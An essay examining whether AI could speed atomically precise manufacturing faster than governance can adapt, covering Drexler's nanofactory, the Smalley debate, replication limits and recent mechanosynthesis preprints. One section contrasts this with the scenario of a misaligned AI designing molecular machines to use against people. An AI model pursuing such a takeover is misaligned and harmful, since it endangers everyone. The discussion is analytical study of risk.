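# Artificial intelligence and molecular nanotechnology: could one developer outrun governance?

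## Atomically precise manufacturing and the argument in outline

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is a proposed way of making objects in which very small machines guide reactive molecules so that every atom ends up in a specified place. Older texts call it molecular nanotechnology or molecular manufacturing. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea between 1981 and 1992. Its central machine would be the nanofactory, which would turn cheap chemicals into large finished products, including more nanofactories. Nobody has built one. So far, laboratory work has achieved only single operations, in which a microscope tip moves one atom or makes or breaks one chosen bond.

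Artificial intelligence matters to APM because much of the unfinished work is design. If AI systems could do most of that work, the technology might arrive faster than laws and institutions could adjust, and it might be developed within a single company. This conditional argument has four premises and fails if any of them is false. How alarming it is depends on what kind of machine a nanofactory would be, which the word "nanotechnology" does little to convey.

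### APM and the other nanotechnologies

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative defines nanotechnology by size, roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), so the term covers particles in sunscreen, stain-resistant coatings, carbon nanotubes and computer chips. When the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy examined APM as a possible global risk in 2015, it excluded nearly all of this. It wrote that nanomaterials, folded DNA structures and atom-resolving microscopes all count as nanotechnology, but that none of them allows programmable manufacturing of large objects.

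Chemists make nanoparticles by the trillion in a vat, and the particles come out similar in size but not identical. Chip-making comes closer to atomic precision because an engineer specifies the pattern, but it still adds and removes material in bulk, through light, etching and deposition. Drexler (1981) observed in *Molecular engineering*, the paper that began the subject, that such methods handle "statistical populations of atoms", so the graininess of matter causes defects as devices shrink. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, an updated edition of his 1986 book, Drexler (2023) calls these methods bulk technology and the atomically precise alternative molecular technology.

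The closest existing thing to APM is the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, which reads instructions from a strand of RNA and adds amino acids to a chain one at a time in the specified order. It is programmable and its products are exact to the atom, but it makes only flexible chains that fold up in water, so it could not make a diamond gear. Drexler proposes extending the ribosome's control over position to stiff, strongly bonded solids, eventually in machines that work dry. This would not involve altering organisms. *Looking Forward*, from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler co-founded, presents molecular nanotechnology as an alternative to biotechnology, one that uses molecular machinery without inserting genes into anything.

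### How a nanofactory would work

In ordinary solution chemistry, heat moves molecules around at random, and two molecules react when they collide in the right orientation with enough energy. The chemist chooses the ingredients, temperature and catalyst, but does not control which molecules meet or where. In mechanosynthesis, a machine holds the reacting molecules and brings them together at a chosen spot to form or break a chosen bond. Drexler pointed out in 1981 that such a machine could select one bond among many similar ones by its position alone, whereas a chemist needs elaborate strategies to do this.

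A nanofactory would string together a very large number of these operations:

1. Small, cheap molecules containing carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen or silicon enter the machine. Sorting devices bind the ones they need and hold them in a known orientation.
2. Mechanisms tens to hundreds of nanometres across carry the molecules along and press them against a growing part, so that each reacts at its intended site.
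3. Bigger mechanisms join the small parts into larger parts, and the joining repeats at greater and greater sizes.
4. The last stage puts together a product that a data file specifies, much as a 3D printer does today.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's survey of machines that build copies of themselves, describes a 1992 design by Drexler that would make an object of about 1 kg and 20 cm across in about an hour, using ten stages of progressively larger machinery. If the smallest parts are about a nanometre across, each stage has to produce pieces roughly seven times as wide as those it receives. No single arm has to place all the atoms of a large object, because trillions of tiny devices work in parallel and later stages handle fewer, larger pieces.

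The speed estimates come from the same sort of reasoning. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler started from molecules travelling at 10 cm per second and spaced 1 nm apart, which gives 100 million reactions a second in each device. He then cut the rate by a factor of 100 to allow for everything else a factory needs. He still estimated that a metre-scale nanofactory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, "given adequate energy inputs and cooling". The figure is more plausible than it looks. A block 100 nm on a side holds around 100 million atoms, so a device of that size, placing one atom per operation a million times a second, would handle its own weight in 100 seconds. That leaves a factor of ten for the rest of the factory, though nobody has built such a machine.

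A nanofactory could make only what its mechanisms and programming language allowed. Drexler used the phrase "universal assembler" as a section heading in 1986, and critics have treated it as his position, but he told Open Philanthropy that APM includes no device that can make every possible object. He also noted that a builder could restrict a nanofactory to a narrow range of safe products.

### Where the idea came from

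The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in 1959 that machines could build smaller machines, which would build still smaller ones, down to the molecular level. Drexler's 1981 paper proposed starting at the molecular level instead. Cells already contain molecular motors, bearings, clamps and production lines, so he argued that engineers should learn to design new proteins, use them to build molecular machines, and use those to build a second generation of machines from materials stiffer than protein.

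In 1981 nobody could predict how a natural protein would fold from its amino acid sequence, but Drexler argued that engineers could still design proteins by choosing sequences that fold predictably. A protein of 1,000 amino acids has about 10^1300 possible sequences, so even if only one in 10^700 folds predictably, engineers have about 10^600 to choose from. In a 1988 note he reported that chemists had designed a small protein from first principles, although the general prediction problem remained unsolved. The steps after protein design have less support. Drexler acknowledged that he was arguing by analogy with nature and existing technology and was not offering a mathematical proof.

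*Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced APM to general readers and already linked it to AI. Drexler distinguished programs that could pass for a person in conversation from programs that could do engineering. He thought engineering programs would matter sooner and would not need humanlike minds. He expected design software to improve gradually until it produced new designs without human help, and to help engineers build the first assemblers, his term then for molecular construction machines. Assemblers would build much faster computers, on which engineering programs might work something like a million times faster than people. Engineers could also "design ahead", planning machines before the tools to build them existed, so that a stock of designs would be ready when the tools arrived. He was worried enough about what might follow to propose testing the first assemblers in sealed laboratories.

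In 2015 Drexler complicated this picture by distinguishing "soft" from "hard" nanotechnology. Soft nanotechnology uses biological molecules that assemble themselves in solution, which he said are difficult to design but relatively simple to make. Hard nanotechnology uses stiff machines that work dry, which he said are simple to design but which nobody can yet make. Clever software should therefore help most with soft nanotechnology. How much it helps with hard nanotechnology depends on whether better designs for soft machines lead to tools that can make hard ones.

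In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler tried to make a conservative, quantitative case. He claimed that reactive molecules could be positioned to about 0.1 nm, that 1 kg objects could be assembled in under 10,000 seconds (just under three hours), and that production systems could double their capital stock in the same time. Open Philanthropy reproduced his list of capabilities but said it did not fully understand the significance, or even the meaning, of many of the items. Chemists and physicists have disputed the physics, most famously the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley.

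### What self-copying would and would not allow

APM sounds transformative, for good and ill, mostly because its capital can keep doubling. Suppose a 1 kg nanofactory makes one copy of itself a day and every copy does the same, which is slow by Drexler's figures. After 10 days there would be about a tonne of nanofactories, after 20 days about a thousand tonnes, and after 30 days a little over a million tonnes. At one copy every 1,000 seconds, the same thirty doublings would take about eight hours.

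Nothing grows like that for long without supplies. Take the case in which the factories are mostly carbon and get it from the air, as Drexler suggested they could. Turning carbon dioxide back into solid carbon needs at least 33 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler guessed that real nanofactories would use perhaps five or ten times the thermodynamic minimum, so 160 to 330 megajoules. A 1 kg factory copying itself daily then draws 2 to 4 kilowatts around the clock, and the demand doubles along with the mass:

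| Day | Factories at the start of the day | Power needed | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 kg | 2–4 kilowatts | one or two electric kettles |
| 11 | 1 tonne | 2–4 megawatts | a wind turbine at full output |
| 21 | 1,000 tonnes | 2–4 gigawatts | two to four large nuclear reactors |
| 30 | 540,000 tonnes | 1–2 terawatts | 30–60% of the world's electricity |

Feedstock would be just as hard to supply. Air holds only about 0.2 grams of carbon per cubic metre, so copying on the thirtieth day would use all the carbon dioxide in some 2,600 cubic kilometres of air. Natural gas would be a better source and would cut the energy needed to about a fifth. But that day's copying would then use roughly a tenth of the gas the world burns in a day, and the gas would have to reach the right places on time.

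Heat is the third limit. By Drexler's multiples, at least four-fifths of the input energy ends up as waste heat. If the factories in the air-fed case cooled themselves by evaporating water, they would use about 340 cubic metres a second on the thirtieth day, roughly the flow of the Seine through Paris. They could build their own solar panels, which by then would cover an area about the size of Belgium.

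The figure of a billion kilograms in a month therefore ignores logistics. Growth would follow the curve for two or three weeks, then slow to the pace at which someone could supply power, material and cooling. But a tonne of nanofactories needs no more electricity than a modest industrial site, and it could make a tonne of products a day. The limits rule out covering the planet in factories within a month, but they do little to stop one owner from going from a desktop machine to a serious manufacturing base in under two weeks without anyone else noticing.

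### Benefits and dangers

The claimed benefits are large and follow from cheap production and small, exact parts. Drexler described a computer with a 1 GHz processor and a few megabytes of storage that would fit in a cubic micron, about a thousandth of the volume of a human cell. A device inside the body could use it to sense a cell's state and respond. He also estimated, conservatively in his view, that APM could cut the power needed for a given calculation by a factor of about a million. Jacob Rintamaki, who hopes to do experiments in the field, offered a rule of thumb for ordinary goods in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (2024). If the calculations hold, he wrote, goods could be ten times cheaper, ten times better and ten times faster to make, and even that might be an underestimate. He gives these figures as an illustration, and nobody has measured such gains.

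The benefits of APM face the same limits as replication, as carbon capture shows. A billion kilograms of carbon products would lock up about 3.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, around one ten-thousandth of what the world emits from fossil fuels in a year. Making a real difference would take another dozen or so doublings and a great deal of clean power, because splitting carbon dioxide takes at least as much energy as burning the resulting carbon would release. Drexler hopes that APM will make the solar cells too. That may be right, but the climate benefit would then come only after a very large build-out of energy.

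The dangers arise at a much smaller scale. Open Philanthropy concluded that APM would probably make it substantially easier to develop new weapons and to produce them quickly and cheaply from a very small manufacturing base. It was especially worried about new kinds of drones and equipment for enriching uranium. A factory that can print prototypes on the spot also speeds up design and testing, including for weapons. Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, told the foundation that states might race for the technology, or use force to keep each other from getting it. Small groups might mass-produce arms that only governments can afford today.

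In the "grey goo" scenario, tiny self-copying machines, or replicators, spread through the living world and consume it to make more of themselves. A nanofactory is a poor candidate for this, since it sits on a bench and stops when someone cuts off its power or chemicals. Drexler has said that such replicators could not arise by accident and that someone would have to design them. He and Phoenix thought them possible in principle but expected other dangers from APM to come earlier and be more likely. Heat limits replicators as it does nanofactories, and Freitas has calculated that a runaway population would produce a large and easily detectable amount of it, according to Rintamaki's summary.

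### The four premises

The argument about AI and APM can now be put briefly.

1. APM is feasible. Something close enough to a nanofactory to matter can exist, even if it falls short of Drexler's numbers.
2. AI could greatly shorten its development, turning decades of work into years or less.
3. Governance would lag behind. Laws, inspectors and treaties would still be catching up when the capability arrived.
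4. One developer would hold the capability first, probably a private company whose AI system did the design work.

If all four hold, one company could expose everyone else to risks they had no say in. It might build a nanofactory, sell access to a model that can design one, publish the designs, or fail to secure the files. No one could recall a design once it had spread.

The conclusion needs all four premises to be true, so two people who find every step plausible might still give it very different odds. Someone who gives each premise a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, ends up at about 6% for the whole argument, while someone who gives each 80% ends up at 41%.

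The premises also affect one another. Faster development leaves less time to make rules, so the second premise supports the third. Its effect on the fourth is less clear. Very fast development could leave rivals behind, but if several companies have similar AI systems, they could all reach the capability within months of each other.

The second premise is also the strongest argument against the best reason for calm in the older literature. In 2015 the specialists Open Philanthropy consulted thought it extremely unlikely that a sudden jump in dangerous capability would surprise a close observer of the field, unless somebody ran a secret "Manhattan Project", and they disagreed about how plausible that was. They were picturing human researchers, who publish, change jobs and order equipment. A company that could privately put thousands of AI systems to work on the problem would have something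 like the secret project without having to hire people for it. It would still need laboratories, which are easier to notice than computation.

The four premises rest on different kinds of evidence. The first rests on demonstrations of single atom-scale operations and on design calculations like those above. The second rests on measured progress in AI, mostly in fields other than APM. The third and fourth rest only on precedent from other technologies, because nobody has ever had an APM capability to govern or monopolise.

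### How this differs from an AI takeover

In a better-known argument linking AI to nanotechnology, a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, designs molecular machines and uses them against people. Rintamaki names Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom among the writers who have discussed APM's promise, and notes that some futurists fear advanced AI could use APM to wipe out humanity, a worry he does not share. The nanotechnology in such stories is mostly an example of what a much cleverer opponent could do, and another weapon could take its place.

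The argument from the four premises does not require the AI to be misaligned. It can be an excellent and entirely obedient engineering tool with no plans of its own. Similarly, according to *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Drexler holds that systems acting as agents need not be on the critical path to transformative effects. The danger comes from what people do with the designs. A company might release them too early, a customer might want them for weapons, a government might seize them, or a thief might steal them.

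Better alignment is the main answer to the risk of AI takeover, but it does little to solve the governance problem, because a perfectly aligned system would still design a general-purpose nanofactory for an owner who asked for one in good faith. Someone would then have to decide who else could use it.

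## Whether such manufacturing is possible, and how far it has come

The first premise is that APM is feasible. For two decades, chemists and physicists disagreed about whether a machine could steer a reaction by position alone, and hardly anyone had tried it in a laboratory. Since the end of 2025, CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has published experiments that bear directly on this question. They demonstrate single operations at very low temperature, so they settle some of the objections but not others.

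### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers" (as quoted by the Foresight Institute). He had two difficulties in mind, which C&EN, the news magazine of the American Chemical Society, set out again in December 2003 when it published a written debate between him and Drexler.

The "fat fingers" problem is a lack of space. When an atom moves in a reaction, several atoms around it also shift as bonds break and form. Smalley thought a machine would have to control all of them at once, and that there would be no room for enough fingers because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms. The "sticky fingers" problem is that a tool can hold an atom only by bonding to it, so the atom may stay on the tool when it is supposed to attach to the product.

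Smalley concluded from these objections that self-replicating "mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that both are objections to mechanosynthesis, not to self-copying in particular. That makes them more serious, since no kind of nanofactory is possible without mechanosynthesis, but if they fail, his conclusion about replication has no other support.

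Drexler answered Smalley in a 2003 open letter, hosted by the Foresight Institute. Like enzymes and ribosomes, he wrote, "proposed assemblers neither have nor need these 'Smalley fingers'". A tool would hold one reactive group by an ordinary chemical bond and bring it to a chosen spot. The neighbouring atoms need no fingers because their own bonds hold them in place. The outcome depends on the geometry and on which of the competing bonds is easier to break.

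Smalley then switched to a different objection, arguing that if assemblers worked like enzymes, they would need water as enzymes do, which would rule out the dry, stiff machinery Drexler wanted. Drexler replied in June 2004 in a letter that appears in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. He wrote that he had heard of scientists who accepted Smalley's conclusions, but of none who would endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water.

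Drexler's argument was logically stronger. Whether a tool releases what it holds depends on two particular bonds, and no general principle makes the wrong one break every time. But his reply did not show that anyone could find a tool and a surface for which the right bond breaks nearly every time, and neither man had the data. In the most relevant experiment, reported in *Physical Review Letters* in 2003, Oyabu and colleagues manipulated selected single atoms on silicon by mechanical force. This showed that mechanical control of a single atom was possible, but not that a chemist could choose the reaction.

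### Reviews that reached no verdict

Congress asked the National Research Council whether such manufacturing was possible, and the council's review of the US government's nanotechnology programme, *A Matter of Size* (2006), devoted four pages to the question. The committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but would not rely on them. It wrote that the range of reactions such systems could perform, and their error rates, speed and energy efficiency, "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding experiments linked to the abstract models.

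This was a fair position, and those four quantities are still a good yardstick. The Royal Society was more dismissive, saying in a report that it had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. But it seems to have looked at little, citing the Drexler–Smalley correspondence, one paper that Drexler co-wrote and the opinion of one Harvard chemist.

Both summaries come from *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, Open Philanthropy's 2015 assessment. It appeared under GiveWell's name because Open Philanthropy was then a project of that charity evaluator. The assessment found no scientific consensus on whether APM is possible, and no generally accepted proof or refutation. Open Philanthropy's staff did not try to judge the physics, but most of the specialists they interviewed thought some form of APM was plausible in principle, with reservations. Philip Moriarty,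 a physicist at Nottingham, expected it to work only for a limited range of materials. Richard Jones, a physicist at Sheffield, doubted that anyone could get from soft, biological machines to hard, dry ones.

The specialists disagreed just as much about timing. Drexler and Chris Phoenix thought that a form of APM with serious consequences might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on a route. The others put it further off. Drexler blamed slow progress on the lack of consensus, while Jones blamed the difficulty of the science. More than a decade later no such technology exists, but the forecast depended on those conditions, so this does not necessarily prove it wrong. Drexler and Jones both favoured the soft path, which AI protein design now supports. Moriarty was more enthusiastic about the hard path, in which microscopes move atoms one by one, and which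 has produced the recent results.

### The record in 2023

"Diamondoid bacteria" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase for the tiny machines that a hostile AI might build. In 2023 a computational physicist searched for laboratory work on such machines and found very little. The main organised effort was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle had led from the early 2000s. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis of diamond, assemble complex structures under program control, run the process in parallel, and finally build a nanofactory. They hoped to finish everything but the factory by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

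Every publication on the collaboration's list was theoretical or computational. Moriarty's team was the only experimental one, and it gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group had ever produced an atomic image of the diamond surface involved, and without such images an experimenter cannot tell whether an operation on the surface has worked. Moriarty's team moved to silicon and made a tiny switch that a microscope tip could flip by mechanical force.

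The critic also worked through one of the advocates' theoretical papers, which simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The tool was a small diamond-like cage with germanium atoms at the corners that held the carbon. Lowering it onto the surface was easy. Withdrawing it was harder because the carbon pair was then bonded to both the tool and the surface, and leaving with the tool was the lower-energy outcome. The tool failed to deposit the pair in four out of five simulation runs. A later paper claimed success in every run with a better simulation, but the critic doubted this.

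That paper also found that loaded tools would fuse if they met, and that a loaded tool would tear hydrogen atoms off its neighbours. Both findings still hold. The critic concluded that nobody had placed even one pair of carbon atoms, and guessed that at the rate of research at the time, nanofactories were at least sixty years away, if they were possible at all.

### An upside-down microscope

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp metal needle less than a nanometre above a surface. A voltage makes electrons cross the gap, and because the current drops steeply as the gap widens, the microscope can map single atoms. Researchers have also used such needles to move atoms since 1990. But nobody knows exactly how the last few atoms of the needle are arranged, and the arrangement can change every time the needle touches something, so chemical reactions that use the tip as an ingredient are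 hard to repeat.

*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025), the first of the CBN preprints, solves this by swapping the roles of probe and sample. The sharp points are identical molecules that stand upright on a flat silicon wafer, and the moving probe is a comparatively blunt silicon crystal. The team etches the crystal into a pyramid about 0.2 mm tall and heats it to 1,200 °C for five minutes, which leaves a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across at the top. As the terrace passes over a standing molecule, the current through the molecule gives an image of the terrace. The experimenters can therefore inspect the end of the probe, previously the unknown part, atom by atom and use it as the workpiece.

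The molecule, which is also the tool, has a diamond-like cage for a body, with one germanium atom in it and three short legs that anchor it to the wafer. A head of two carbon atoms sits on the germanium, capped by an iodine atom that keeps it from reacting too early. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors, and the design recognisably descends from tools they had designed on paper, which also combined two carbon atoms, germanium and a diamond-like cage.

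To use a tool, the team raises the voltage until the iodine comes off, which leaves the outer carbon atom with an unpaired electron and makes it highly reactive. They line up this carbon with a chosen hydrogen atom on the probe and set the voltage to zero so that no current flows. Then they bring the probe and tool 200 picometres closer together (a picometre is a thousandth of a nanometre), pull back and take an image, repeating the process 50 picometres deeper each time until something changes. In the example they describe in full, the hydrogen moved across at a depth of 350 picometres. They then moved the probe to a fresh molecule and used it to confirm that a single hydrogen atom was missing from the chosen place. The procedure worked in 27 of 28 trials.

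The hydrogen's energy is about 2 electronvolts lower on the carbon than on the silicon, but an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts blocks the transfer when the two sides are far apart. Pushing them together lowers the barrier until it disappears. The experiments run at 4.4 K (about −269 °C), where the typical thermal energy is about three thousand times smaller than the barrier, so heat cannot be driving the transfer.

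The method relies on both cold and vacuum. The chamber pressure is below a trillionth of an atmosphere because an activated tool would react with almost any stray molecule that reached it.

### Putting carbon down

Removing an atom is easier than adding one, and the sticky-fingers objection was mainly about adding. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same tool to deliver its two-carbon head. They first removed two neighbouring hydrogen atoms from the probe with voltage pulses, which left a pair of reactive silicon atoms on either side of a shallow trough in the probe's surface. They then positioned the uncapped tool under the pair, set the voltage to zero and pressed the two together. When they separated them, the bond between germanium and carbon broke, and the two carbon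 atoms stayed on the probe, spanning the trough.

The researchers repeated this at neighbouring sites to build an X-shaped pattern of nine two-carbon units, or 18 carbon atoms. They could also press a second tool onto carbon already in place, extending it into a chain of four atoms. At 4 K, the carbon structures stayed unchanged for days, and the two-carbon units for up to weeks. The table gives the counts from this paper, the hydrogen experiment and a companion paper.

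| Operation | Surface and temperature | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one chosen hydrogen atom | Hydrogen-covered silicon, 4 K | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place one two-carbon unit | Hydrogen-covered silicon, 4 K | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second unit beside it | Hydrogen-covered silicon, 4 K | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend the first unit to four carbons | Hydrogen-covered silicon, 4 K | 45 of 49 | 92% |
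| Extend the second unit to four carbons | Hydrogen-covered silicon, 4 K | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Leave carbon on a site with no preparation | Bare silicon, 4 K | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | Bare silicon, 4 K and 77 K | 163 of 163 | 100% |

The four carbon steps on hydrogen-covered silicon form one sequence, which ends with two four-carbon chains side by side. If the steps are independent, about 70% of attempts at the whole sequence would succeed without repairs.

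The team calculated that the carbon's bond to the tool is slightly stronger than its new bond to the surface, at 5.20 against 5.14 electronvolts. If anything, the carbon should therefore have gone back with the tool at the release step. It stayed on the surface more than nine times in ten, which is encouraging for APM but also a reason to be cautious about relying on simulations for this kind of chemistry.

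Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, show how much the result depends on preparing the surface. They lowered the same tool onto bare silicon, with no hydrogen layer to block the wrong sites, and lifted it again. Carbon stayed behind in only 54% of attempts, and in many of the others the tool came away with a silicon atom. The carbon that stayed could settle in any of three positions. The team could aim for a particular arrangement for at most about five operations.

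So the team made a tool for the other reaction, designed to bond to silicon atoms and pull them out. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the head more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool pulled out a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The team then used it to remove about ten silicon atoms in sequence, making an L-shaped pit.

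Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem was therefore real, but chemists can design around it, at least for these few reactions on silicon. The critic who complained in 2023 that nobody had managed to place a single pair of carbon atoms also identified a real difficulty, but CBN has done it on silicon. Diamond remains as hard to work with as Moriarty found it, though this matters less than it might seem because Drexler used diamond in *Nanosystems* mainly as a test case.

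The "fat fingers" problem remains in a milder form. The success rate in the carbon sequence was lowest at the last step, where the tool had to reach a unit right beside a four-carbon chain. Cowie and colleagues found the same unwanted structure there more than once. They suspect that the tool bonded to the wrong chain, or that the new chain joined its neighbour. With 32 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from 68% to 93%, so the decline may be partly chance. But crowding gets worse as a structure grows, and nobody has yet tried to build a crowded one.

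### How much rests on the company's word

All these papers are preprints by CBN's present or former staff, who have an interest in the outcome. Blue and colleagues declare that they have filed patents and that the company wants to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing. They say the underlying data are the company's intellectual property, available only on reasonable academic request. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company fund the work. The one form of review Blue and colleagues describe is using Microsoft Copilot to simulate referees' comments.

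The identity of the products is also partly inferred. The team identifies a four-carbon chain by comparing its image with a simulated one, by calculating that other arrangements would have much higher energy, and by observing how the tool's imaging changes once it has lost its head. One feature of the simulated image is missing from the real one, which they attribute to limited resolution. For the two-carbon unit, there is also evidence from a second method. In *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026), CBN researchers made what they take to be the same structure by using electrons to strip hydrogen from adsorbed gas molecules. Because both methods were used by the same company, confirmation with another laboratory's instrument would count for more.

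Outside comment in the summer of 2026 was favorable but added no measurements. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) described the carbon paper as pre-publication and another step forward. *Mechanosynthesis*, a June 2026 article from a cryonics publication, argued that the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems had turned out to be design problems rather than fundamental barriers. Cryonics needs molecular repair to work, so its advocates have a stake in that conclusion, but the article also listed independent replication as an open question.

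Cowie and colleagues cite some support from other groups' earlier work on moving single atoms vertically, including a 2023 paper by Bothra and colleagues on transferring gold atoms with a carbon radical. The general claim that force can drive a chosen reaction at a chosen place doesn't depend on CBN, but the case for manufacturing also needs the yields, and those do depend on CBN.

There is also no obvious second company doing the same thing. Atomic Machines, a Californian start-up that announced $250 million in funding in October 2026, calls its system the Matter Compiler, but it makes devices with features of a few microns, according to The Vanguard USA's *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a fast relay*. A micron is thousands of atoms wide.

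### From a few operations to a product

A 93% success rate is excellent for a single reaction but far too low for a long series of them. If each step works 93% of the time and nothing corrects the errors, a series of 100 steps, which would place 200 carbon atoms, would succeed about 0.07% of the time, or roughly once in 1,400 attempts.

If the operators could spot and undo every failure, 100 good steps would take only about 108 attempts. The inverted microscope is well suited to spotting failures, because the team already takes an image after each approach. Undoing them is harder, but Blue and colleagues did it once in a simple way, by going back to remove an extra silicon atom that an operation had left on the surface.

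Cowie and colleagues sorted the failures in their carbon work, which allows a fair test of how far repairing errors could go. Of 351 attempts in the sequence, 24 went wrong. In nine, the tool pulled off a nearby hydrogen atom, a hazard that simulations had predicted for the older tools. That fault looks repairable, since researchers reported in 2017 that they had mechanically bonded single hydrogen atoms back onto silicon. But eleven failures left one-off features that the team could not explain. If those could not be repaired but all the others could, 100 steps in a row would still all succeed only about 4% of the time.

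The same problem applies to silicon removal, even though all 163 attempts succeeded. That record is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.8%, and at that rate 100 steps would all succeed only 16% of the time. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million operations without a failure.

A working machine part would need error rates of that order. The 100 nm block from the earlier speed estimate contains 100 million atoms, so building it at two atoms per operation would take 50 million operations. To have an even chance of no uncorrected errors, the error rate would have to be about one in 70 million, some five million times lower than 7%. Real parts could probably tolerate some misplaced atoms, which would relax the requirement, but nobody knows by how much because nobody has made such a part.

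The next problem is that each CBN tool molecule makes only one delivery, after which the operators move on to a fresh one. This works for nine deliveries, but the molecule weighs about nineteen times as much as the two carbon atoms it carries, so building a kilogram of carbon product this way would use up about nineteen kilograms of custom-made molecules. A factory would have to reload its tools, and every reloading is another reaction that needs reliable chemistry. Freitas and Merkle have studied reloading in theory, but the published CBN experiments do not include it.

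The products so far are also nearly flat. The longest chain is four carbon atoms, bonded to the silicon at both ends. Inside a diamond crystal, every carbon atom has four neighbours. Building one means adding atoms on top of others, closing rings and keeping the unfinished surface from rearranging itself. This requires more kinds of tool, including ones that add hydrogen or place a group of atoms in a particular orientation. According to *Mechanosynthesis*, conference abstracts suggest that CBN is working next on carbon fragments with hydrogen attached, for which orientation matters.

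The gap is greatest in speed and parallel operation. Besides the 1 kg object in under 10,000 seconds, *Nanosystems* calls for more than a million operations per second in each device. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so at two atoms per operation, meeting both targets takes around 2.5 million billion devices working at once. If each device were one of those 100 nm blocks, all of them together would weigh only about five grams. CBN has one probe, which works with one molecule at a time and stops for an image after each approach. Even at one operation a second, which is surely generous, a single probe would need tens of millions of times the age of the universe to build the kilogram.

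Some of the delay comes from human handling, which software may remove. Oak Ridge National Laboratory researchers have built an AI system that manipulates individual molecules, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). Running many probes at once is harder. Barrera and colleagues made a chip with an array of silicon points about four microns apart, but only to check the points' shape with an ordinary microscope. At that spacing, a square millimetre would hold around 60,000 points. Each would need its own position control, accurate to a fraction of an atom's width, because a difference of tens of picometres determines whether an approach succeeds. Packing tools closer together would also bring back the risk of loaded tools reacting with one another, which CBN currently avoids by spreading its molecules thinly.

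Drexler's designs run at room temperature, but the carbon results are all from 4 K. The silicon-removal tool worked as reliably at 77 K as at 4 K, which is encouraging. A factory could in principle run cold and in vacuum and still make goods for use outside it, as chip plants do with their vacuum chambers. But it would cost far more to run, and cooling was already one of the limits on a nanofactory's growth.

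Of the four unknowns in the 2006 review, researchers now have numbers for a few reactions and their error rates, but nothing comparable for speed or energy efficiency at scale. The claim that chemistry forbids mechanosynthesis has become hard to defend, even allowing for the lack of replication. Laboratories have demonstrated control over single operations, in sequences of about ten at most, but not a factory, any part of one, or a tool that can be used twice. Error rates could still stop improving well short of what a machine needs. Premise 1 is more likely to be true than it was in 2023, but beyond the first few atoms it still depends mainly on Drexler's calculations. The guess of sixty years or more assumed that research would continue at its 2023 pace, which AI could change, according to the second premise.

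## How much AI could shorten the work

The second premise is that AI could shorten decades of work on APM to years or less. This would require AI to be good at the kind of thinking APM needs, and a shortage of thinking to be what holds APM back. Researchers have measured AI's abilities in many fields, but rarely in this one. Most of the disagreement is about what holds APM back, which is harder to establish than AI's abilities.

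### Drexler's case and his caveats

Protein design, the first step in Drexler's 1981 plan, proved possible but very difficult, and he looks back on 40 years of disappointing progress. In his recent essay *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he argues that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, has removed this obstacle. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape a chain of amino acids will fold into, and newer generative models propose proteins that have never existed. Drexler expects the pattern to repeat at later stages: "Design will again be the bottleneck, and AI will again set the pace."

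He is right about proteins. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures. They estimate that laboratory methods would have taken about 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. They also note that AlphaFold mostly outputs finished structures, and that experiments still give finer detail on the properties that matter for drugs.

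AI can predict protein structures, but as of 2022 nobody had demonstrated the soft path's first real milestone, a protein device that holds a reactive molecule and places it at a chosen spot. Drexler's essay contains no example either. AI has removed an obstacle near the start of this path. Drexler predicts that the later obstacles will also be design problems, but this has not yet been observed. The recent progress at CBN was on the hard path and came from a better instrument and a well-chosen molecule.

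Drexler is more careful than some of the people who cite him. He writes that the physical principles are straightforward but the chain of required developments "remains long", running through protein engineering and then several more generations of materials and devices. He also asks readers to treat the essay as a heads-up and not as a key part of his wider argument. "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary," he writes, because more ordinary advances in robotics, production capacity and research automation would have broadly similar implications. If he is right, AI could transform manufacturing before anyone builds a nanofactory.

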